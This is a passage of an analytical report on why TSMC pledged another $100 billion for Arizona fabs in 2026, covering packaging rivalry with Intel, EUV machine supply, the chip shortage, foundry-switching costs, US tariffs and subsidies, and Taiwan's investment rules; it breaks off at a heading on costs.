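Intel is further along in packaging, where it has a named outside customer. Its EMIB-T technology, which Arthur Lai and Haas Liu asked Wei about, competes with TSMC's CoWoS. Both let an AI processor exchange data with the memory stacks beside it through thousands of wires that are normally too fine for the substrate, the small board at the base of a chip package.

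CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC places the processor and memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with fine wiring, and then mounts the assembly on the substrate. In the original version, the interposer is a large sheet of silicon, which is expensive. A newer version, CoWoS-L, uses a cheaper material with small pieces of silicon set into it where the wiring has to be finest.

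Instead of an interposer, EMIB uses small silicon bridges that Intel embeds in the substrate only at the edges where two chips meet. It therefore uses much less silicon and can make very large packages more cheaply. EMIB-T adds vertical connections through each bridge. These bring power straight up from below, which the newest memory stacks need, and make it easier to adapt a design that began with another company's packaging. The drawback is that the substrate becomes harder to make.

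TSMC is also trying to lower its costs. Wei told Laura Chen of Citigroup that most of its advanced packaging is still CoWoS and that a cheaper alternative needs about another year to mature. He told Lai that Intel's version "looks good, according to the newspaper" and that he hoped it would succeed, because any easing of the packaging shortage helps TSMC sell wafers.

This argument depends on Wei's premise that packaging and wafers are separate businesses. Intel's deal with Microsoft gives that premise some support. On the day of Tan's announcement, the two companies said Microsoft would use EMIB for chips it designs itself, making Microsoft the first outside customer to confirm publicly that it would use EMIB. 박 points out that the agreement is separate from the 18A-P contract. So a large customer has bought Intel's packaging and, as far as anyone has announced, did not buy its wafers in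 the same deal.

But Wei's example, the packaging specialist ASE, is weak because ASE has no leading-edge fabs and so could not have sold wafers to its packaging customers. Intel can sell its packaging customers wafers too. A customer that uses EMIB-T has to share its designs and production plans with Intel's engineers, and it finds out whether Intel delivers on time. Wei names customer trust as one of three things that win foundry business, and packaging is a relatively cheap way for Intel to earn some.

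TeraFab followed a similar course. TrendForce says early speculation about Intel and Tesla concerned packaging, including EMIB, before Musk said that Tesla would use 14A. Because this was speculation rather than an initial contract, it doesn't prove that packaging led to Tesla's plan to use 14A. On balance, Wei is right about the short term, when extra packaging lets TSMC sell wafers it otherwise couldn't. Over five years or more, packaging could well help Intel win wafer orders too.

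### ASML's machines

No rival can add much leading-edge capacity without EUV machines, which only ASML makes. ASML sold 48 of them in 2025, and in July 2026 it announced the 2028 expansion that Chan raised on TSMC's call. In October, Shilov (2026) reported in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* that ASML had promised to expand again after a $13 billion quarter. Demand was still likely to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and some customers were already eager to secure orders for 2030.

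A shortage of machines protects the market leader, since a rival with money and customers still has to wait for them. More machines would help Samsung and Intel, but also TSMC, which says it plans with its suppliers well in advance. Huang told investors in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks in TSMC's expansion, but he did not say how many machines it had reserved. Installing a machine and bringing it into use takes time, so machines built in 2028 would mostly affect chip supply from 2029.

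TeraFab could take a large share of the extra machines if it went ahead as planned. Over the summer it told ASML that it might need as many as 100 between 2027 and 2030. That is about 25 a year, more than half the number ASML sold in 2025. At up to $400 million each, 100 machines would cost as much as $40 billion, more than twice the budget for TeraFab's first phase.

ASML seems to doubt that these orders will come, although Jin (2026) reported in *ASML уже подстраивает свои мощности под Terafab*, on the day of TSMC's call, that ASML was already adjusting its capacity to suit TeraFab. According to 范's December account, ASML leaves most of this possible demand out of its production forecasts because people inside the company consider Musk's schedule too aggressive.

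Musk said in October that suppliers had sped up their shipments. However, The Information reports that ASML has postponed delivery of TeraFab's first machine from the end of 2026 to early 2027 because TeraFab's test line isn't ready. An earlier report put the delivery in mid-2027. In either case, the delay comes from TeraFab's own construction, so a larger supply of machines would not fix it.

### Near and distant threats

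By the names of their nodes, both Samsung and Intel will be ahead of TSMC on American soil for at least part of 2027.

| Manufacturer | Leading-edge production in the US | Known customers for it |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 3-nanometer in the second half of 2027; 2-nanometer probably in 2028 | Its existing American customers |
| Samsung | 2-nanometer in 2027 | Tesla |
| Intel | 18A now; 18A-P for an outside customer at an undisclosed date | Intel itself; one unnamed company |
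| TeraFab | Intel's 14A, with a target of late 2028 | Musk's companies only |

The 2028 date for TSMC assumes that its third fab, which will start receiving equipment in September 2027, takes about as long as the second to reach volume production. Node names are not exactly comparable between companies, and TSMC's 3-nanometer chips may be as good for many purposes as a rival's 2-nanometer ones. But a customer that insists on the newest technology made in America will be able to get it from Samsung or Intel before TSMC offers it in Arizona.

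Samsung is the more immediate threat because it has a fab about to open, a signed American customer and strong reasons to cut prices, though it can take only a small amount of business at first. Intel could eventually do TSMC more harm, since several of TSMC's biggest customers are reportedly studying Intel's 14A process. But Intel is short of capacity, and any 14A orders would mostly come near the end of the decade. TeraFab is at most a distant threat.

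The $100 billion pledge will not produce wafers in time to meet the nearest of these threats. TSMC has given no dates for the new Arizona plants, but its plans in Texas suggest how long a new site can take. Downing (2026) reported in *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* that TSMC filed in November 2026 for a $22.6 billion plant in Brazos County, next to TeraFab's county, that would not start production until 2031. Arizona may be faster, because TSMC already has staff and suppliers there. Even so, TSMC had promised the fabs that will compete with Taylor in 2027 and 2028 before July. By the time the newly pledged fabs open, their competitors could include Samsung's second Texas fab and Intel's 14A.

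## Customer demand and the risk of lost orders

In July 2026 TSMC could not make enough leading-edge chips for its existing customers. Even a company with no rivals would want to fill those orders, so the shortage created customer pressure whether or not Samsung and Intel were a threat. That pressure becomes competitive when a buyer who cannot get enough wafers starts preparing to use a second supplier.

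### The size of the shortage

According to TSMC's transcript of the July call, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said analysts were assuming that demand for chips at 3 nanometers and below was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply, and he asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei called the gap "very big" but gave no number. Nothing in his reply suggests that he thought the analysts' range was too high.

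TSMC's building plans are better evidence of demand than Wei's descriptions of it, because TSMC has to pay for them. At its technology symposium earlier in the year, the company projected that its 2-nanometer capacity would grow by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, nearly tripling in two years. When Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs asked whether this still held, Wei said the figure was now bigger. TSMC is also adding capacity at an older node, 3 nanometers. In a Chinese transcript of the October earnings call, 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026), Wei says that TSMC does not normally expand a node once it has reached its planned capacity. But TSMC had just decided to build a fourth new 3-nanometer fab, in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, in addition to the three already planned.

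In July Wei expected strong demand until "probably 2029, 2030", though he said there might be a dip before then. Three months later he said demand was "still far above our capability today to supply" (ABC News, 2026, *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*). Customers kept raising their requests, so he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). But TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*).

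TSMC could shrink the shortage by raising prices until some buyers gave up, but Wei told Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan that he did not want to squeeze customers out of the market. He joked that he would like to charge four or five times as much, and said customers could not survive it. Charging less than it could makes TSMC's shortage larger, but also gives customers one less reason to leave.

TSMC therefore has to ration its wafers. Wei said the company works with customers to balance supply among different kinds of AI processor. In September, DIGITIMES's *台積3/2奈米、CoWoS仍吃緊 AWS、聯發科、TPU產能配置有變* (2026) reported that 3-nanometer, 2-nanometer and CoWoS packaging capacity were still short, and that TSMC was reallocating capacity as large customers changed their orders. While the shortage lasts, losing an order costs TSMC little, because another customer will take the capacity.

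Wei said he raised the 2026 capex budget because of demand, pressure from customers and more expensive equipment, reasons that also point to demand more than to rivals. When Haas Liu of Bank of America asked which part of demand was behind the increase, Wei answered, "It's all AI related, everything." Higher equipment prices mean that some of the extra money buys no extra capacity, but Wei did not say how much.

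### Checking the customers' forecasts

Wei does not simply add up what customers ask for. He told Hariharan that he believed every one of them was telling the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because chief executives have to be aggressive.

When TSMC's customers compete for the same orders, their combined forecasts can easily exceed real demand, even if each forecast is honest. If a cloud company needs 100 processors and two chip designers each expect to supply 70 of them, TSMC receives forecasts for 140. A shortage can inflate the total further, since a buyer who expects to get only part of an order may ask for more than it needs. TSMC guards against this by comparing the sum of its customers' forecasts with its own estimate of the whole market.

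TSMC also checks whether data centers will be ready for the chips. If a building has no power, the processors meant for it go into storage and the customer orders fewer the next year. In January 2026, TSMC's managers said the big cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's wafers were now the main bottleneck, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In July Wei said TSMC was checking the buildings, their locations and their racks. By October TSMC had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply in the United States, and Wei said the results were good.

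Those inspections matter because the cloud companies have an interest in persuading TSMC to build. TSMC also looks at their finances and capital spending, according to 박. TSMC gave this assurance on a day when Asian technology shares were falling sharply, amid doubts about whether AI companies could keep paying for their data centers.

Even so, an inspector can only see projects that have already started. These show what customers will need over the next two or three years, but the Arizona fabs pledged in July may not produce anything until about 2030. To judge demand that far ahead, TSMC has its customers' product plans and its own confidence in AI. The evidence of a shortage is therefore much stronger for the fabs TSMC is already building than for those it added in July.

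### Why changing foundry takes years

A chip designer cannot send the same design to a different foundry, because each foundry has its own transistors and design rules, such as how close together two wires may run. To switch foundries, the designer first studies files that describe how the new foundry's transistors behave. It then orders a test chip to check whether real circuits match those descriptions.

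If they do, engineers lay out the whole chip again for the new process. They also need compatible versions of any circuits they license from other companies, such as connections to memory. The engineers then check the first complete chips for faults, and a serious one can mean new masks and months of delay. Meanwhile, the foundry must reserve enough capacity, which may mean ordering and installing machines. Output then rises gradually as the foundry improves its yield.

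Moving between TSMC's own processes can be much easier than switching to Intel or Samsung. TSMC designed A13, a smaller version of A14, so that customers can carry their A14 designs over.

Wei's estimate of about five years probably covers more than the customer's part of the work. Earlier on the same call, he said it takes more than five years to develop a technology and a product, prepare the capacity and reach high volume. For A14, he said five to seven years. Those periods include the time a foundry spends developing the process, which a designer moving to Samsung's 2-nanometer node or Intel's 18A does not have to wait for. Two or three years seems possible for an experienced designer if the foundry has spare capacity. Tesla, which was already familiar with Samsung, allowed about two years for AI5. Five years is more plausible for a designer that is new to a foundry and chooses a node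 still in development, such as Intel's 14A.

The delay is real and protects TSMC for now, though Wei also has an interest in making the move sound slow. Building a new manufacturer takes even longer. A veteran analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expected TeraFab to need five to ten years and saw no effect on TSMC in the short to medium term.

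Once a customer has moved to another chipmaker, the same delay makes it harder for TSMC to win that customer back. The customer has paid for the redesign and its engineers know the new process, so they may well use it for their next chip too. TSMC might have to wait several years for another chance. Even a customer that keeps most of its orders at TSMC can use a working second supplier to bargain over price.

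TSMC therefore has most reason to act before a customer begins preparing to move orders to a rival. At that point its sales have not yet suffered, so its record revenue in 2026 does not prove that it had nothing to fear from rivals.

Some buyers seem to be looking elsewhere. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* says that chip companies have started to diversify because TSMC cannot supply enough. Intel has signed an outside customer for 18A-P, which fits this account. Musk has gone further with TeraFab. 박 (2026), in *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"*, reports industry fears that a customer who learns manufacturing from its partner could later compete with that partner.

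In October Wei said TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of TeraFab's capacity, a sign of how short of capacity TSMC was. He insisted that TSMC would have to run any joint plant. This condition would keep TSMC's manufacturing knowledge from a potential rival, although he did not give that as his reason.

Most customers are in a weaker position than Musk. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in the supply chain took the main message of the October call to be that TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly. A chip designer that badly needs wafers in 2027 will hesitate to annoy TSMC, which makes most of them.

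The balance could change after the shortage, especially because TSMC depends heavily on a few buyers. Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research suggested in July that its five largest customers were becoming more important than ever. Wei said this did not concern him because the AI industry also had many new players. They could replace a large customer's orders while capacity is scarce, but perhaps not once TSMC has spare capacity.

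### An example of lost orders

An example with hypothetical numbers shows how much of an expansion's value could come from keeping orders away from rivals. In this example, TSMC can supply 100 units and customers want 130. A third of the orders it cannot fill go to a rival, and the rest wait.

| | Before expansion | After TSMC adds 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | 100 | 120 |
| Demand | 130 | 130 |
| Unmet orders | 30 | 10 |
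| Orders that move to a rival | 10 | 3.3 |
| Orders that wait | 20 | 6.7 |

The expansion lets TSMC sell 20 more units. About 6.7 of them would otherwise have gone to the rival, and the customers for the other 13.3 would have waited. By volume, competition accounts for a third of the benefit. But if the waiting customers would have bought from TSMC later anyway, the expansion only brings their orders forward, and only the 6.7 units would have been lost for good. Without a rival, TSMC would still gain from expanding but would have less reason to hurry.

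The result depends heavily on the assumption that a third of the unmet orders move. That share is probably too high for any single year, because redesigns take time and Intel is also short of capacity, but it could be too low over five years.

The size of the shortage matters less. If demand were 150, the top of the analysts' range, the same expansion would cut unmet orders from 50 to 30 and lost orders from 16.7 to 10, so it would still save 6.7. Even if Wei had given Sanders a number, outsiders would not know how much competition mattered without also knowing how many disappointed customers leave, and TSMC has published nothing on that.

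The example applies equally to a fab in Taiwan. Location would affect the result only if customers insisted on American wafers for more than 10 of the 30 unmet orders. A Taiwanese fab could then fill fewer than 20 of those orders, so it could not use all of its 20 extra units to fill the gap.

### Why American customers want American plants

TSMC is answering the shortage mostly in Taiwan. In October Wei said it planned five or six plants abroad over the next several years, compared with the 13 in Taiwan. The month before, Rick Tsai, chief executive of the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek and a former head of TSMC, asked suppliers from the stage of a Taipei trade fair for more capacity in 2027, 2028 and 2029. 閔 (2026), in *輝達砸千億挺聯發科！蔡力行向台積、日月光喊話：3年產能多多益善*, reports the request as half a joke, but MediaTek expected more than $2 billion in revenue from custom data-center chips in the fourth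 quarter alone. Tsai was asking for volume, which a fab in Tainan could provide as well as one in Phoenix.

Wei has not publicly distinguished customers' requests for more capacity from requests for capacity in America. In October he said most of TSMC's large US customers had asked it to expand, and he linked the search for sites outside Arizona to their demand and to government help (三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／德州建廠有機會？ 魏哲家證實*). His July explanation used almost the same words as one he gave in October 2025, when he credited "leading U.S. customers" and federal, state and city governments (AZ Big Media's *TSMC revenue jumps 40.8%, looks to secure more land in Arizona*), so it does little to explain why TSMC added $100 billion when it did.

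Customers have been more specific, although all the statements below predate the July pledge. Several concern security of supply. In November 2022 Bloomberg reported that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had told staff in Germany that Apple would buy chips from Arizona. He said it was probably not a sound strategy for the world to get 60% of its processors from any one place. He was speaking at an internal meeting more than two years before Trump returned to office, so he had little reason to say this for political effect.

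When Nvidia announced plans in April 2025 to build AI supercomputers in America, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American manufacturing would help the company meet demand and make its supply chain more resilient. That July, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said chips from TSMC's Arizona plant would cost between 5% and 20% more. She thought the extra cost was worth paying, citing supply problems during the pandemic.

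Su's remark shows that at least one large customer would pay extra for Arizona wafers. Wei confirmed in October 2026 that TSMC's prices vary with where the chips are made and the technology used, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026). But during a shortage, a customer may pay the higher price only because TSMC has no Taiwanese capacity left to sell, rather than because it prefers Arizona.

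Making wafers in the US also gives customers limited security while the chips still need packaging in Taiwan. Nvidia's Blackwell processors were in mass production in Phoenix by July 2026, according to Techzine's *TSMC pledges $100B more for US investment* (2026), but a blockade of Taiwan could still have cut off supply of the finished product. For customers who care about security, the packaging plants in the July pledge may be as valuable as the fabs.

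Political credit is harder to document, because companies rarely admit to seeking it. When Huang visited Phoenix in October 2025 to celebrate the first Blackwell wafer made there, he praised Trump's vision of bringing industry back to America. Apple has publicly pledged to invest in the US, and it counts spending with American suppliers toward that pledge. According to Techzine, part of the original $500 billion pledge was for TSMC's Arizona site, so Apple's orders there help it meet its commitment.

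None of the three chief executives gave tariff relief as the reason in these statements. But Cook stood beside Trump at the White House in August 2025 when the president said companies building in America would escape a planned tariff on chips, and Cook raised Apple's pledge by $100 billion that day. Customers can want both tariff relief and secure supply, and secure supply is easier to defend in public. The executives' statements better support secure supply as the motive, since Cook's remark to staff came before the tariff threat, but the timing of the larger commitments also fits tariffs.

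TSMC could more easily lose customers who want American-made wafers than those who only want volume, because Samsung and Intel will offer newer nodes than TSMC in the United States for at least part of 2027. A tariff that led more customers to ask for American chips would therefore give TSMC a stronger reason to build in Arizona, but it would also give Samsung and Intel more potential customers until those fabs open.

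## US trade and industrial policy

In its 16 July release, the Commerce Department presented the $100 billion as the result of a trade and investment deal the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026. At the groundbreaking on 4 December, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also said the Arizona investment had come out of negotiations with Taiwan that Trump had asked him to conduct, according to The Independent's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026).

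In the July release, which NIST also posted, Wei thanked Lutnick and the administration but gave his usual reason for investing, demand from American customers. He did not mention the deal. Raymond Greene, head of the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), the unofficial US embassy, also gave mostly commercial reasons. He said TSMC would be closer to its largest American customers and could respond to them faster, according to Focus Taiwan's *AIT welcomes TSMC's additional US$100 billion U.S. investment pledge* (2026).

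### The January deal

AIT and its Taiwanese counterpart in Washington signed the deal on 15 January. No company was a party to it. The law firm Thompson Hine noted in *U S and Taiwan sign agreement on trade investment* (2026) that the two sides had not yet released the full text, so the terms are known mainly from a U.S. Department of Commerce fact sheet, *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*.

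According to the fact sheet, Taiwanese companies will make at least $250 billion of new direct investments in American chip, energy and AI production. Taiwan will also provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to help its companies finance further projects. In return, the United States would cut its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods, the general tariff Trump introduced in 2025, from 20% to no more than 15%. Taiwanese chipmakers that build in America would also get better terms under any future chip tariff.

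The second $250 billion differs from the first because it consists of credit guarantees. A credit guarantee is a promise to repay a lender if the borrower cannot, and it leads to investment only if companies take out the loans. Even so, NTD's *US, Taiwan Reach $500 Billion Chips Deal* (2026) adds the two sums together in its headline, and the Commerce Department called the second "additional Taiwan investment" in its July release. TSMC has ample cash and hardly needs a guarantee, but its smaller suppliers might.

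A broader trade agreement followed in February. The US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* says only that the January memorandum "contemplates" that Taiwanese companies will invest much more. Taiwan still had to submit the February agreement to its legislature for review.

The general tariff soon changed, because the reciprocal tariff lost its legal basis and Washington turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers unfair trade practices (TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026)). Some Taiwanese goods faced a 10% duty from 24 July, eight days after TSMC's pledge (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026)). Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said this rate was not final because it depended on a separate US investigation into excess manufacturing capacity (Focus Taiwan's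 *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026)). The tariffs that matter most to TSMC come under another law. The Taiwan Institute of Economic Research expected the Section 301 tariffs to have little effect on advanced chipmaking, TechNews reports.

### The chip tariff

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. In December 2025 Lutnick reported to Trump that chip imports posed such a threat, because the United States fully manufactured only about 10% of the chips it required. Trump responded on 14 January 2026 with a proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026).

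The proclamation imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips and products containing them, and it took effect on the day of the Taiwan deal. Lutnick had recommended a second phase, a "significant" tariff on chips in general, with relief for companies that invest in American production. Trump said only that he might consider it.

Even the narrow tariff has little effect on TSMC's main business. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) explains that it covers AI processors within certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth. It exempts those for American data centers, where most such processors go, and chips for several other uses, including research and startups. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half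 of 2026 with no meaningful tariff paid. A 25% duty on all of them would have come to about $36 billion.

The exemption was under review when TSMC made its pledge. The proclamation required Lutnick to report on the data-center chip market by 1 July so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. Stan found the report was still unpublished in late August, so TSMC's customers could not be sure their imports would stay exempt.

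On 2 September Lutnick said the administration was still working on a broader chip tariff. Companies that produced in the United States would not pay it, and those that did not build there should expect to, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* describes the exemption as applying to companies that "commit to" American manufacturing. The difference could matter a great deal to TSMC because, if a commitment is enough, a pledge could exempt it from the tariff years before the fab opens. By early December the administration had not introduced the broad tariff.

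### What an added fab could be worth

According to the Commerce Department's January fact sheet, a Taiwanese company building a US plant may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties during construction. It would pay a reduced rate on imports above that quota. Once the plant is complete, the company may import 1.5 times its new capacity duty-free.

This rule is not in force. The fact sheet applies it to "future" Section 232 duties, and Cheng said in January that the two sides had not yet settled the final rates and quotas, according to Focus Taiwan. An example can still show what TSMC might gain if the United States adopted both the broad tariff and the promised ratios.

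Suppose TSMC adds a fab that can make 25,000 wafers a month, half the combined capacity it planned in 2022 for its first two Arizona fabs. Suppose also that a wafer sells for $25,000, the tariff is 25%, and the quota is annual. The price and tariff rate are not published terms.

| | During construction | After completion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the new fab, wafers a year | 300,000 (planned) | 300,000 |
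| Duty-free ratio | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Duty-free imports, wafers a year | 750,000 | 450,000 |
| Duty avoided on those imports | $4.7 billion a year | $2.8 billion a year |

TSMC can still supply 750,000 wafers untaxed after completion, despite the smaller ratio, because the finished fab makes 300,000 of them in America. TSMC would avoid four times as much duty at the 100% rate that Lutnick threatened in January.

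But these figures are probably too high for one more fab in Arizona. TSMC is already building there, so it would pay the reduced rate, not the full one, on imports above its existing quota. If that rate were 15%, an added fab would save TSMC $2.8 billion a year during construction instead of $4.7 billion.

The extra quota is also useful only if TSMC would otherwise exceed its existing one. The City of Phoenix expects Arizona to have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometers and beyond. For every 100 such wafers, Arizona would make 30 and TSMC could import another 45 duty-free, so three quarters could reach the American market without tariffs. North American customers account for about three quarters of TSMC's revenue, but many of their chips go into products sold in other countries. The last one or two fabs in the plan might therefore add exemptions that TSMC doesn't need.

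The importer of a finished processor is often a chip designer or a server maker, and it is not clear from the fact sheet how such a company would use TSMC's quota. The larger ratio applies only during an "approved construction period", so TSMC, which had no firm schedule in July, might have to agree on one with the government.

### Grants and tax credits

The US government also helps pay for construction. TSMC's CHIPS Act award provides up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans for the first three Arizona fabs. In return, TSMC agreed to share profits above a certain level with the government and, with some exceptions, not to buy back shares for five years.

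The Commerce Department's July release does not mention a new grant. Lutnick called the CHIPS Act's subsidies too generous in a December 2025 interview, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's U.S. investment could top US$200 billion* (2025). By then, the administration had turned Intel's unpaid grants into shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the administration did not plan to ask for shares in TSMC, because TSMC was increasing its American investment.

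The investment tax credit could be worth much more. Congress created it in the CHIPS Act at 25% of the cost of qualifying buildings and equipment, and in July 2025 raised it to 35% for property that enters service after 2025. Both fabs and packaging plants can qualify. A company can receive the credit as a payment even if it owes no tax, but it may have to repay the money if it substantially expands chipmaking in China within ten years.

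If all of the new $100 billion qualified, the credit would be worth $35 billion, more than five times the grant. Companies claim it through their tax returns, without negotiating an award. Wei may have been referring to the credit when he told analysts that TSMC had government support "although we don't announce it".

The 2025 law kept a condition that construction must begin by the end of 2026. TSMC started its fifth fab less than four weeks before that deadline. Trump joined local leaders at the groundbreaking for the fab, which *President Trump speaks at TSMC groundbreaking ceremony in north Phoenix* (Corrado, Pardo and Spector, 2026) calls the site's fifth phase. But that fab was part of the March 2025 plan, and the plants TSMC added in July would probably start later. Treasury rules sometimes let a company treat several buildings on one site as a single project, which could help the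 later plants qualify. Otherwise, they would depend on Congress extending the deadline.

The credit therefore gives TSMC a good reason to start work quickly, but a weaker reason to pledge more plants without dates. It also covers only part of the extra cost of building in America. At the low end of CNBC's estimate, an American fab costs four times as much as a Taiwanese one, and it would still cost 2.6 times as much after a 35% credit.

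### Taiwan's rules and response

Taiwanese companies need their government's approval for large investments abroad. Wei said in June that TSMC would announce a new American plan only after getting that approval, so officials in Taipei presumably knew about the July pledge beforehand. The government also owns about 6% of TSMC through a state fund, far too little to control the company.

Taiwan also tries to keep the newest technology at home. Officials long said that overseas plants must stay at least one generation behind Taiwan's, and in late 2025 they began to speak of two. The effect on Arizona depends on whether they count A16 as a separate generation from the 2-nanometer node. TSMC plans to start volume production of A14 in 2028. If A16 counts, the 2-nanometer node will then be two generations behind, and the third Arizona fab could begin making 2-nanometer chips that year without breaking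 a two-generation rule. If it doesn't, TSMC might have to wait.

The rule is less of an obstacle for the plants that TSMC added in July, which may not open until about 2030. It affects which node they can run when they open, but not how many plants TSMC can build. It also fits TSMC's usual practice of starting new processes in Taiwan.

Taiwan's Cabinet, the Executive Yuan, said in response to the pledge that it respected companies' expansion in the United States to meet global demand and backed TSMC's continued expansion at home (Chuang, *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home*, 2026). In January, Cheng had similarly called the trade deal "not an industrial relocation" but an expansion of Taiwan's technology industry (Bloomberg Government, *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad*, 2026).

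Neither government's account of the investment is good evidence of why TSMC acted, because each has a political reason to describe it as it does. Lutnick gets credit if the public sees the investment as the result of his negotiations. Taiwan's leaders are safer describing it as a response to demand, because many people in Taiwan worry about losing the "silicon shield", the protection the island is thought to get from foreign powers' dependence on its chips. American officials have added to this worry. Lutnick said in January that he wanted to move about 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain and capacity to the United States, according to TrendForce.

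### Whether the January total included the $100 billion

Press reports around the signing suggest that American negotiators already expected something like the July pledge. Martin, Eastland and Lee (2026) reported in Bloomberg's *Trump Team Nears Taiwan Trade Deal With More US Chip Investment* that TSMC was expected to commit to at least four more Arizona plants. The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal said at least five, according to TrendForce. Six months later, Wei told analysts that the new money would probably pay for "four or more" plants.

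In an interview reported by NTD, Lutnick said the United States had given Taiwan credit for $100 billion of the $250 billion because of TSMC's March 2025 pledge. This does not fit well with the fact sheet, which describes the whole $250 billion as new. Lutnick expected TSMC to follow with an even larger investment, "possibly doubling in size in America".

If the credit counted toward the $250 billion, Taiwanese companies had $150 billion left to promise after January. TSMC's July pledge would reduce this to $50 billion. In September, Lutnick said he expected Taiwan to announce another $20–30 billion under the trade agreement, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026). That would leave $20–30 billion to promise.

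TSMC's July pledge of $100 billion was most likely part of the $250 billion total in the January deal, so adding the two would probably count the same money twice. Neither government has published a tally that would confirm this. If the pledge was part of that total, the Commerce Department is right that it is connected to the deal. But the deal may not have caused the investment, because TSMC may have already planned the plants before negotiators included them.

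### Whether the deal caused the pledge

The Commerce Department's argument depends partly on timing. The deal came six months before the pledge, but TSMC's expansion was under discussion before the deal. In December 2025 Lutnick predicted that TSMC's total US investment could pass $200 billion. When he announced the deal in January, he said TSMC had just bought "hundreds of acres" next to its Arizona site. TSMC announced plans to increase its capital spending the same day, according to a news story from LexisNexis (2026).

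The talks may still have influenced TSMC, since they had also begun before January. TSMC could have bought the land because it expected a deal. But a company short of capacity could be expected to buy land and plan this spending with or without a deal.

The deal promises to reward American capacity, but in July there was no broad chip tariff from which TSMC could be exempt. If TSMC was responding to trade policy, it was to a threat of tariffs and a promise of relief, both fairly credible. In August Trump imposed a 15% tariff on polysilicon, a raw material for wafers, and Taiwan's government pointed to exemptions for chip companies with American investments (Chuang 2026, *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff*). The tariff came too late to influence the pledge, but it shows that the administration was willing to grant such relief.

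The timing of the pledge also fits the threat, though it could easily be a coincidence. In his January proclamation, Trump said he could take further action under Section 232 if trading partners did not reach agreements within 180 days, or did not carry them out. The 180 days ended on 13 July, three days before TSMC's announcement. But TSMC reports its second-quarter results in mid-July every year, and an earnings call is a natural occasion to announce a large investment.

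TSMC also pledged an extra $100 billion in March 2025, ten months before the deal and its promised quotas existed. Both times, demand from American customers was strong and the president was threatening to tax imported chips. So TSMC did not need the deal to make a pledge of this size, though it may have needed the threat. The deal strengthened the case for Arizona over another site and probably helped determine when TSMC announced the new plants. It is much less likely to explain why TSMC wanted more capacity.

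### How a tariff depends on rivals

A chip tariff would affect TSMC even if it had no competitors, because customers would pay more for imported chips and might buy fewer. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated in June that ending the data-center exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and put about $450 billion of planned data-center capacity at risk of cancellation, delay or a move abroad, according to Stan. The group represents companies that would pay the tariff, so it has an interest in a high estimate, but some loss of demand is likely.

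The tariff threat is more serious for TSMC because Samsung and Intel can make chips in the United States. If TSMC charges $25,000 for a wafer in Taiwan and the tariff is 25%, an American buyer pays $31,250. Intel could charge $30,000 for a comparable wafer from Arizona and still be cheaper. TSMC could then lose the order, whereas without these rivals the buyer would have to pay the tariff or go without. The effect would be limited at first, because both companies have little American capacity for outside customers, but it would grow as Samsung fills its Texas fab and Intel expands.

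The US government, which would set these tariffs, also owns nearly a tenth of Intel. It would decide TSMC's quota and perhaps approve its construction schedule, while a high tariff on Taiwanese chips could raise the value of the government's Intel shares. TSMC therefore has reason to stay on good terms with Washington, and a large public pledge is one way to do that. But the quotas promised in the January deal would let TSMC import more chips from Taiwan tariff-free each time it adds American capacity, which would remove much of the price advantage a tariff would give Intel.

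## Costs, and how analysts read the investment

TSMC pays more to build and run a fab in Arizona than in Taiwan, so a chip shortage alone doesn't explain its decision to invest another $100 billion there. The extra cost is smaller than the best-known figure, but large enough to worry investors. Analysts and scholars disagree about what TSMC gets in return.

### What costs four to five times as much

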